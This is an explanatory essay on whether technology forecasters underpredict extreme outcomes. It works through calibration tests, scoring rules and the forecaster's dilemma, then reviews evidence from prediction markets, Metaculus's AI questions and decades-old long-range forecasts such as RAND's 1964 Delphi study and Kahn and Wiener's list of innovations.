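# Do Forecasters Underpredict Extreme Outcomes of New Technologies?

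## What the claim means and how it can be tested

Technology forecasts predict how fast a technology will improve, what it will cost, how many people will use it, and what growth or harm it will bring. Companies, governments and researchers use them to plan. A common complaint is that these forecasts cluster around moderate outcomes, while real results are more often extreme, with the technology either changing far more than people expected or hardly getting anywhere. If the complaint is right, it matters especially for artificial intelligence, because many estimates of how likely AI is to transform society or cause a catastrophe come from asking people.

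Two results from one tournament show why the claim is hard to judge. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. But hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, more than the median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The Olympiad result alone would suggest that forecasters are too cautious about new technology, while the hydrogen result alone would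 suggest that they are too optimistic.

### Three claims under one name

A forecaster can express uncertainty with a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible values of a quantity. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance that a new device will have fewer than 6 million users in ten years, a 45% chance that it will have between 6 and 10 million, a 45% chance of between 10 and 14 million, and a 5% chance of more than 14 million. The median forecast is 10 million, because the forecaster thinks the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. The range from 6 to 14 million is a 90% prediction interval, because the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number will fall within it. An extreme outcome is one in the highest or lowest few per cent of the distribution implied by forecasts or by the past record. In this example, 5 million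 and 15 million users would both be extreme outcomes.

Showing that such a forecast was wrong takes a set of outcomes rather than one, since the forecaster did allow for 15 million. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 separate events, about 20 of them should occur. If 50 occur, the forecaster should have said 25%.

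The complaint that forecasts are too moderate can refer to three different calibration failures, which people often confuse when arguing about it. First, medians may be too low, so that well over half of outcomes land above them. Second, prediction intervals may be too narrow for what people know, which psychologists call overprecision. Outcomes then fall outside the intervals too often, on both sides. Third, small probabilities may be too small, so that events given a 2% chance happen more than 2% of the time, even if the middle of the distribution is well calibrated.

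The table shows what each failure would look like if the forecaster always issued a normal (bell-shaped) curve like the one for the device. The last column covers an outcome of 18 million users or more, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance under that curve.

| What is wrong with the forecasts | Outcomes above the median | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Outcomes above the "1 in 2,000" level |
|---|---|---|---|
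| Nothing | 50% | 90% | 0.05% |
| Medians too low by one standard deviation (2.4 million users) | 84% | 74% | 1.1% |
| Intervals half as wide as they should be | 50% | 59% | 5% |
| Only the far tail too thin | 50% | 90% | 1.25% |

In the bottom row, the true distribution matches the forecast up to 14 million users. Beyond that point it is heavy-tailed, so very large values are much more common than under a normal curve. In the tail used here, the chance of exceeding a value falls by three quarters each time the value's distance from the median doubles. The chance of more than 18 million users is 1 in 80, and the chance of more than 26 million is 1 in 320. Under the normal curve, the chance of more than 26 million is less than one in a billion. The two distributions differ mainly on outcomes that a forecaster will rarely see in an ordinary career.

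All three faults multiply the number of far surprises by twenty or more, so we can't tell from a run of them which fault the forecasters have. The remedies differ. Forecasters with biased medians would need to raise every estimate, and those with narrow intervals would need to widen them in both directions. Those whose tail is too thin would need to give remote outcomes more probability without changing the middle of the forecast.

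The two tournament examples are weak evidence against the claim about direction, since the forecasters expected too little of AI and too much of hydrogen. They fit the claim about narrow intervals better, but don't establish it. The median forecast for hydrogen was $4.50 and the outcome was $7.50, but a median doesn't show how much probability the forecasters assigned to prices above $7.

### Grading a probability

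Researchers compare forecasters using a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The log score, for which lower is also better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 2.3, 2% scores 3.9 and 0.1% scores 6.9, and the score rises without limit as the probability approaches zero.

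Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. Reporting 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090, where lower is better. Reporting 2% gives 0.096, and reporting 30% gives 0.130. The small penalty for reporting 2% instead of 10% is an early sign of the trouble that scoring rules have with rare events. Under the log score, the expected scores are 0.325 for the honest report, 0.409 for 2% and 0.441 for 30%. The choice of rule still matters because proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

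### Why clustered forecasts prove nothing

Median forecasts would vary less than outcomes even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. The claim that forecasters underpredict extremes often starts from a plot of this pattern, but the plot alone doesn't establish the claim.

Write each outcome as the point forecast plus an error. If the forecaster has used the available information well, the error has no relation to the forecast, since any such relation would be something the forecaster could have corrected for. The variances (squared standard deviations) then add up:

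variance of outcomes = variance of point forecasts + variance of errors

Outcomes vary partly for reasons nobody can foresee, so good point forecasts must vary less than outcomes do. The gap is larger for less predictable subjects. For example, if outcomes have a variance of 100 and current information accounts for a fifth of it, ideal point forecasts have a variance of 20. Their standard deviation is about 4.5, compared with 10 for the outcomes.

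If a forecaster stretched the forecasts away from their average until they varied as much as the outcomes, the average squared error would rise from 80 to about 111. Forecasting the long-run average every time would do better, with an error of 100.

One can test whether forecasts cluster too much by fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, a method that goes back to *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969). If forecasters use their information well, the line has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the forecasts were too bunched, because outcomes moved further than the forecasts did, and a slope below 1 means they were too spread out. In nine sets of annual forecasts for the American economy, mostly covering 1953 to 1963, every slope was below 1. Eight were between 0.91 and 0.97, and the one for spending on plant and equipment was about 0.61.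 These forecasts were, if anything, not clustered enough, and their larger fault was that they tended to underestimate national product and consumption. Each set has ten or eleven observations, on series with strong upward trends, so the results are poor evidence about new technologies.

Two complications apply to technology. First, the variance rule holds for means, and the median of a lopsided distribution can be far from its mean. If a device has a 90% chance of 1 million users and a 10% chance of 100 million, the correct median is 1 million and the mean is 10.9 million. Outcomes will on average be far above the median even if every forecast is correct. A test for bias in medians therefore has to count how many outcomes exceed them and ignore by how much. Second, forecasters can agree with each other without being confident. A hundred forecasters may all give a median of 10 million users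 while each thinks that 1 million or 50 million is quite possible.

### The forecaster's dilemma

We also can't test the claim by picking developments that turned out extreme and looking back at what people had predicted, as some arithmetic will show.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of a signal, which the forecaster knows, and noise, which nobody can know in advance. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and outcomes have mean 0 and variance 2. The base rate of an outcome of 3 or more is 1.7%. The ideal forecaster predicts a normal curve centred on the signal with a variance of 1, which is the best forecast anyone could make with the same information.

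In the cases where the outcome was 3, there was usually both a favourable signal and good luck. Signal and noise have equal variance, so each contributes half of the outcome on average. The signal in these cases therefore averages 1.5, as does the ideal forecaster's median. The signal still varies around that average, with a variance of one half. The probability that the forecaster had given to "3 or more" averages 11% over these cases, which is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.5/√1.5, or 1.22.

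So a perfect forecaster, examined only on these cases, seems to have forecast only half the actual outcome and given the event too low a probability, at 11%. The forecaster's 90% intervals contain an outcome of 3 only 58% of the time. But 11% is more than six times the base rate, and the signal didn't justify a higher probability. If we group all the cases by forecast instead, outcomes average 1.5 when the forecaster's median is 1.5, and the event happens 11% of the time when the forecaster gives it an 11% chance.

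Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed how misleading it can be. In their simulation the signal was weaker, making up a third of the total variance. They compared the ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who knew the same signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster. When full probability forecasts were scored, the extremist again had a much worse log score overall but a better one on the extreme cases.

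The reversal occurs because a scoring rule applied only to extreme outcomes is no longer proper. A forecaster who knows that only outcomes of 3 or more will count does best by putting all the probability there, or as Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their examples of judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes include the economists who became famous for foreseeing the financial crisis and the Italian seismologists whom a court convicted in 2012 for giving no warning of the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

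Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang reached a related result in their 2010 paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, which showed that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts in the newspaper data who had scored a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

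In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the dilemma disappeared when the signal was strong, because an ideal forecaster could then predict most extreme outcomes. The dilemma is most severe where prediction is hard, as it surely is for technology ten or fifty years ahead. Collections of famous failed predictions are therefore close to worthless as evidence about forecasters in general, whether they list breakthroughs that experts dismissed or revolutions that never came. The Olympiad result alone is no better as evidence, because well-calibrated forecasters who give a 2.3% chance to many events will see some of them happen.

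### Tests that do work

Sound tests select their cases before anyone looks at the outcomes. The simplest test is coverage, which takes every 90% interval that a group of forecasters issued and counts how many contained the outcome. About 36 out of 40 independent intervals should, and any count from 33 to 39 would be unremarkable. As the table above shows, a low count can come from bias as well as from intervals that are too narrow, so it helps to record whether each missed outcome fell above or below its interval.

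A fuller test uses the outcome's position within its forecast distribution, meaning the share of the probability that the forecaster had placed below it. For the device, an outcome of 10 million users has position 0.5 and an outcome of 14 million has position 0.95. Over many forecasts the positions of a calibrated forecaster spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a histogram of them is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe how to read the departures:

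- A U-shape often means that the distributions were too narrow. With intervals half the proper width, 26% of outcomes land in the top tenth of the forecast distribution and 26% in the bottom tenth.
- A hump in the middle means that they were too wide.
- A slope from one side to the other means bias. With medians one standard deviation too low, 39% of outcomes land in the top tenth and 1% in the bottom tenth.

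A flat histogram doesn't prove that forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation with the same signal and noise as the worked example and compared four forecasters over 10,000 rounds. One was ideal. One ignored the signal and gave the same broad distribution every time. The other two made errors that cancelled out over many rounds. All four had nearly flat histograms, and their 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes. They differed in sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, while those of the forecaster who ignored the signal were 4.65. Forecasters can easily be calibrated by being cautious, but their forecasts may then be too broad to be useful.

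Pooling forecasts from different fields can also make opposite biases look like overprecision, and the AI and hydrogen pair is a small example. Suppose that forecasts run one standard deviation too low in one field and one standard deviation too high in another. Together they put about 20% of outcomes in each outer tenth, giving the histogram the U-shape of overprecision. Overprecision is in a sense the correct reading, because forecasters who can't tell which way they will err in a new field ought to give wider intervals. But a separate histogram for each field would show the opposite biases.

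Coverage and the histogram are weak tests of the far tail, where a forecast can be badly wrong even if its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. Scoring rules don't solve this problem either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines a two-part condition for calibration in the tail. Both parts must hold as a chosen threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome.

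The part about occurrence concerns whether outcomes pass the threshold as often as the forecasts implied. The measure is the number of outcomes that pass the threshold divided by the sum of the probabilities forecasters gave to passing it. This ratio should approach 1, and a higher ratio means that forecasters underestimated the risk. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't arise because the sum includes every forecast, even those for cases where the outcome stayed below the threshold. In the worked example, the ideal forecaster's probabilities for "3 or more" average 1.7% over all cases, which equals the base rate, so the ratio is 1.

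The part about severity tests whether the outcomes that passed the threshold exceeded it by as much as the forecasts implied. To do this, one takes the portion of each forecast distribution above the threshold, rescales it to add up to 100%, and checks whether the outcomes are spread evenly across the percentiles of the rescaled distributions. Both parts are necessary. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster whose probabilities of passing any threshold are right on average, but who uses irrelevant information in each case. When a large outcome occurs, this forecaster has badly underestimated its size.

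Their examples also show that a history full of extreme outcomes doesn't mean every forecast should have had a heavy tail. In one, each outcome follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, but the rate at which the tail dies away varies from case to case. In the version they simulate, a case with the average rate has about 1 chance in 22,000 of an outcome above 10. Across all cases, the chance is about 1 in 150, because the few cases with slow-dying tails supply nearly all the large outcomes, so the pooled record is heavy-tailed. A forecaster who knows the rate in each case issues light-tailed forecasts, while one who doesn't has to issue the heavy-tailed distribution, and both are tail calibrated. Whether each forecast for a new technology should have had a heavy tail therefore depends on whether forecasters could have told in advance which technologies were the volatile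 ones.

The drawback of the tail test is that it needs a lot of data. Allen and colleagues applied it to rainfall in Europe, where forecasts and outcomes accumulate quickly. Suppose instead that forecasters have answered 200 questions about technology and gave a 2% chance of an extreme result on each. We would expect four such results. If twelve occur, the ratio is 3, which is strong evidence that the forecasters underpredict extreme results. If eight occur, the ratio is 2, but chance alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in twenty, even if 2% was the right probability for each question. These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If many of them concern the same technology, one surprise can lead to several others, and eight extreme results may provide little more evidence than one.

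## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets provide the best evidence against a general tendency to underpredict, because they have produced far more settled forecasts than any other source. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents is a forecast of about 70%. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus members state probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them.

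### The million-forecast study

Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues tested the calibration of 1,014,122 forecasts from these four platforms. PNAS published the study in October 2026, following a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. The forecasts span ten years, twelve domains and horizons from a few hours to several years. According to the published abstract, which Tabarrok reproduces in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The pattern held across the platforms and in many of the domains.

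*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information had yet to arrive. They became more accurate later, mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Suppose that 1,000 contracts all start at 40%, and 400 of the events eventually happen. Later, 500 of the contracts stand at 70%, and 350 of those events happen. The other 500 stand at 10%, and 50 of those happen. The forecasts are calibrated at both times, but the average Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.24 to 0.15. The early calibration is evidence against the claim that forecasters underpredict extreme outcomes, since a habit of expecting too little change should distort forecasts most when people have little other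 information.

In some domains, the platforms showed a consistent bias. Their probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections. The technology result is the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters underpredicted extreme outcomes, at least for questions where "yes" means that something new happens.

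But forecasts can be too high on average and still too low for unlikely events. Suppose 100 technology contracts are at 60% and 50 come true, while another 100 are at 3% and 6 come true. The forecasts imply 63 events and only 56 occur, even though the unlikely events happen twice as often as forecast. Evidence about extreme outcomes therefore has to come from the contracts with low probabilities.

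### The favourite-longshot bias

Researchers have studied bets on longshots, the outcomes that bettors think unlikely, for decades, starting with horse racing. They usually find that these bets cost too much and that bets on favourites cost too little, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, trace the finding to work by Mukhtar Ali on more than 20,000 races, in which bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones. If people treat extreme technological outcomes the way bettors treat longshots, they will overestimate the probability of those outcomes.

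Economists disagree about the cause. Some bettors may enjoy a small chance of a large payoff and accept a poor price for it. Others may misjudge small probabilities. A third explanation depends on how much private information the bettors hold compared with the noise in their bets. A taste for risky payoffs can't be the only cause, because the same pattern appears on Metaculus, where no money is at stake. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* grouped the site's forecasts by probability and found that those near 0% were too high and those near 100% were too low.

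Markets also offer little reward for correcting an overpriced longshot. If an event has a 1% chance and its contract costs 5 cents, a trader who bets against it pays 95 cents for something worth 99 on average. The expected gain is about 4% before fees, and the trader may have to wait months for it.

A disease market from 2026 may be an example. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May, Polymarket traders gave a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, as Ahart reported in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). The price had dropped to 5% by early June, with about $14 million traded. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the chance of a global outbreak as "very, very low". One market can't show whether 5% was wrong, but the early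 price looks like a reaction to alarming news.

### Differences by subject and time

The bias is far from uniform. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it with 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The method fits a line that converts prices into actual frequencies:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price and q is how often events at that price happened. The intercept a measures any general lean towards yes or no. If a is near zero, we can read the slope b as in Mincer and Zarnowitz's test. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. When the slope is above 1, events priced below 50 cents happen less often than the price implies, and events priced above 50 cents happen more often.

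The table gives Le's Kalshi slopes for four periods before a contract closes. The last column gives the actual chance implied by a 10-cent price more than a month before closing, calculated from the slope alone.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month | Actual chance at 10 cents, over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2% |
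| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 5% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 7% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 5% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 11% |

At the longest range, longshots are overpriced in every subject except entertainment. Politics is unusual in that its prices are compressed toward 50 cents at nearly all ranges. The same pattern appears on Polymarket, where the average slope is 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. It also appears in a simple count that doesn't rely on the fitted line, in which political events priced at 75 cents on Kalshi happened about 89% of the time.

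Compression toward 50% is closer to evidence against the complaint that forecasts are too moderate than evidence for it, because it raises the probability given to unlikely outcomes. A trader who moves an event from 2% to 10% has stated a more moderate probability, but has also given the unlikely outcome five times as much chance. Raising the longshots further in these political markets would make the prices less accurate.

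In Kalshi's political markets, prices were more compressed in large trades than in small ones, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This difference was much less certain on Polymarket. The smaller differences in the table also deserve little weight, because trades on the same event are correlated. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise.

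In short-range weather markets, unlikely outcomes happened more often than traders expected, as the claim predicts. With less than an hour to go, the slope of 0.69 means that an outcome priced at 10 cents had an actual chance of about 18%.

Qiu and Qiu examined this in more detail, comparing prices with results for 2,189 Polymarket events on the daily high temperature in ten cities from December 2025 to May 2026. Each event offers several temperature ranges, one of which must win. The ranges that were cheapest two days before the daily peak won about 0.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The gap then shrank, and from nine to three hours before the peak the cheapest ranges were slightly underpriced. The error was much larger for favourites priced between 75 and 95 cents, which won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices six hours before the peak implied.

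In July 2026, Qiu and Qiu estimated what someone could have earned by betting against longshots and against favourites, ignoring the costs of finding a trading partner. Bets against longshots won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.23% after fees. Bets against favourites won only 20.7% of the time and returned about 51%, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 184 trades. Traders seem to have spread too much money over unlikely temperatures when they knew little, then become too sure of one temperature once they had a good idea of the answer.

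This suggests that forecasters don't always overprice unlikely outcomes. Whether they do may depend on how informed they feel. Experts who think they understand where a technology is heading could behave more like the weather traders in the last few hours than the political traders a month ahead, although temperature markets are too different to establish that.

### Metaculus's review of its AI questions

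An older review by Metaculus covers resolved questions about AI, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numeric answers. The questions range from AI capabilities to company funding, laws and export bans, so the results aren't a pure test of forecasts about technical progress.

Metaculus scored two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction is the median of the members' forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to members with good records, then "extremises" the result by moving it away from the middle. For numeric questions, the site used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no questions of the form "will the value be below x?". Lower is better for both scores.

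| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Ranked probability score, 88 numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The baseline is a forecast of 50% on every yes-or-no question and an even spread over the possible range on every numeric one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on hard questions, so a score of 0.207, which seems only slightly better than 0.250, doesn't necessarily mean the site's AI forecasts were near chance, as critics had described them. Someone who forecasts only 29% or 71%, and is right about the odds each time, also scores about 0.207. When Metaculus simulated outcomes on the assumption that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

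The result is compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. If the questions are independent and about this hard, chance can move the share of events that happen by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so a considerable bias towards "yes" or "no" could have gone unnoticed. Metaculus referred readers to an earlier analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon on whether AI progress had been faster or slower than forecast, and said that too few questions had resolved since then to update it.

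The evidence of a problem is clearer on numeric questions. In the discussion under the review, one of its authors wrote that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising made this worse. This is overprecision, because the forecast distributions were too narrow whether the outcomes fell above or below them. Extremising may also explain why the Metaculus Prediction beat the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions but lost to it on numeric ones. It can help by moving an underconfident 60% to 70%, but it does harm when it narrows a distribution that is already too narrow. The Metaculus Prediction also gives extra weight to good forecasters, which could account for part of the difference.

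### What markets leave untested

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary events in the near future. Sports account for two-thirds of the Kalshi trades that Le collected. Le's data has no technology category for either exchange, and Polymarket's technology launches fall under "other", along with celebrity events and internet memes. Le's longest time horizon is anything over a month. The million-forecast study's finding on technology is the most relevant result here, because that study has a technology category and horizons of several years. Those horizons are still short compared with the decades over which people forecast transformative AI.

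An average slope close to the ideal of 1 can also hide opposite errors. In Le's data, political markets have a slope of 0.93 between one and three hours before closing. Most of the trades in that group concerned the Trump administration and had a slope of 1.08. Contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, with prices much too near 50%, while those on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, so their prices carried almost no useful information. The same could happen within technology if traders expected too much of product launches and too little of scientific advances.

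Miscalibration is hardest to detect for very unlikely outcomes. Le left out all prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where most extreme outcomes, as defined here, would lie. Kalshi contracts can't trade below 1 cent, so a contract at that price could have a chance of 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. On an ordinary calibration plot, events that happen 4% of the time after a forecast of 2% are only two percentage points from the diagonal, although forecasters have underestimated the risk by half.

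Yes-or-no contracts also don't measure how far an outcome goes past the threshold. A contract on whether a device will pass 10 million users pays the same at 11 million as at 100 million, so traders could price it perfectly without realizing that 100 million was possible. Such contracts can be used to check occurrence but not severity, in the terms of the tail test that Allen and colleagues proposed, unless someone lists a series of them with rising thresholds.

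Finally, a contract exists only if somebody thought of the question. Newsworthy possibilities that don't happen, such as a feared pandemic, appear in market data as overpriced longshots, while breakthroughs that nobody imagined don't appear at all. This selection makes markets look more prone to overprediction than their traders may be.

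## Long-range technology predictions checked decades later

Prediction markets are too young to test forecasts that run for decades, so the evidence comes from old predictions whose dates have passed. People usually cite either experts who dismissed what was coming or enthusiasts who expected too much too soon. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a useful flying machine would require the discovery of some new metal or force, and the Wright brothers flew two years later. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. Among the enthusiasts, physicists since the 1950s have been promising fusion power within a few decades, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

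Long-range technology forecasts have erred in both directions. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, since nobody lives in an underwater city or commutes by helicopter. But wireless telephones surprised even some of the people who promoted them. Lists of either kind of error prove little because the cases are chosen by their outcome. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reported that most arguments he had seen on the subject, on both sides, were such lists.

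A fairer test includes both correct and incorrect predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and experts did little or no better than non-experts. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. If forecasters had generally expected too little change, their predictions of change should have been more accurate.

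### The RAND panels of 1964

The best-known early attempt to forecast technology systematically came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected answers from 82 people, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, on developments up to fifty years ahead. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The study had six panels and four rounds. For each development, the report gives the median of the dates by which the experts thought it had an even chance of happening.

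Some of these dates moved a lot between rounds. The median for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed, so the growing agreement doesn't show that anyone had learned more about the date.

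The panels shared much of Simon's optimism about AI. The science panel expected automated translation by 1983 at the latest, and controlled fusion power between 1983 and 2000. The report's forecasts for 2000 also included "high-IQ machines", which the automation panel's list defined as machines that could answer the printed questions of a standard IQ test and score above 150. AI systems of the 2020s can do much of this, so that forecast looks a few decades early rather than simply false. Fusion still supplies no commercial electricity. Scoring the forecasts by hit rate would count both as failures and hide this difference.

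Developments that nobody listed are harder to count. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They had asked the science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible, which encourages people to list what they want. The 31 science items and 25 automation items they published include no home computer and no portable telephone. A hit rate doesn't count such omissions, so a list can look much too optimistic even when the forecasters missed some of the largest changes of the period.

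One of the RAND forecasts was clearly too low. The panel expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020 (Bauman, 2020, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*). Gordon and Helmer pointed out at the time that the experts' forecast was lower than a simple extrapolation of past growth.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight reviewers grade these forecasts. They judged fewer than half to be good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes the difference to the underlying technologies in that field getting steadily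 cheaper and more capable, which lowered the cost of the next innovation and brought in more people to work on it.

Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation, interpreted "very likely" as a confidence of 90 to 95%, but about 45% of the hundred forecasts were correct. This is a large calibration error in the direction of expecting too much. However, most of the forecasts depend on the same assumption, that the pace of the 1950s and 1960s would continue, so they are not a hundred separate tests.

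Kay (1998) argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that this assumption was the main mistake. Someone who projected the progress of 1966 forward would have expected far too much in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's finding that the computing forecasts did best, because a reviewer can mark a forecast of widespread computers as correct without asking how cheap or powerful anyone expected them to be. In the terms of the tail test described earlier, Kahn and Wiener did well on occurrence in computing but may still have done badly on severity.

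Who grades the forecasts also matters. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and noted that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for himself. These are different forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's, so the gap may not be due to generous marking, but an outside panel is better evidence. Forecasters don't always judge their own work favorably. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast that turned out to be too optimistic. Many had become disillusioned with the whole project.

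### Grading hundreds of forecasts at once

Larger studies pool forecasts from many documents. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) evaluated about 300 technology forecasts to see which of nine features were associated with accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts of more than ten years were the least accurate, and were worse than random guesses by the team's own baseline. Carie Mullins, one of the authors, extended the work for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate about timing than those based on opinion.

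Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts put events too early about as often as too late. A follow-up study shows why this balance isn't enough to conclude that forecasters have no general bias in either direction.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), to look only at forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including the RAND report and *The Year 2000*, and was able to check 435. The forecasts cover population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1972 document predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, which counts as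 a success because the rule allows more than eight years of error on a 28-year forecast.

The success rate was 35% overall and 37% for the 128 technology forecasts. The table leaves out twelve forecasts with very large timing errors, as Mullins did, and separates the failures into two groups. "No date found" mostly means that the event hadn't happened by 2018. That group also includes some failed forecasts that a current condition would continue, for which Mullins didn't look for a date.

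| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened much earlier or later | No date found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 78 | 38 (49%) | 14 | 26 |
| Judging trends qualitatively | 36 | 15 (42%) | 10 | 11 |
| Models | 108 | 41 (38%) | 22 | 45 |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 40 (31%) | 24 | 64 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 (17%) | 9 | 39 |
| Other | 15 | 8 (53%) | 5 | 2 |
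| All | 423 | 152 (36%) | 84 | 187 |

Like the earlier study, the report concludes that long-range forecasts are equally likely to put an event too early or too late. This conclusion rests on only 236 forecasts, because the other 187 predicted events that hadn't happened and so had no timing error to measure. Many of those 187 are the most overoptimistic forecasts. Counting them as "too early" would make overprediction much more common than underprediction.

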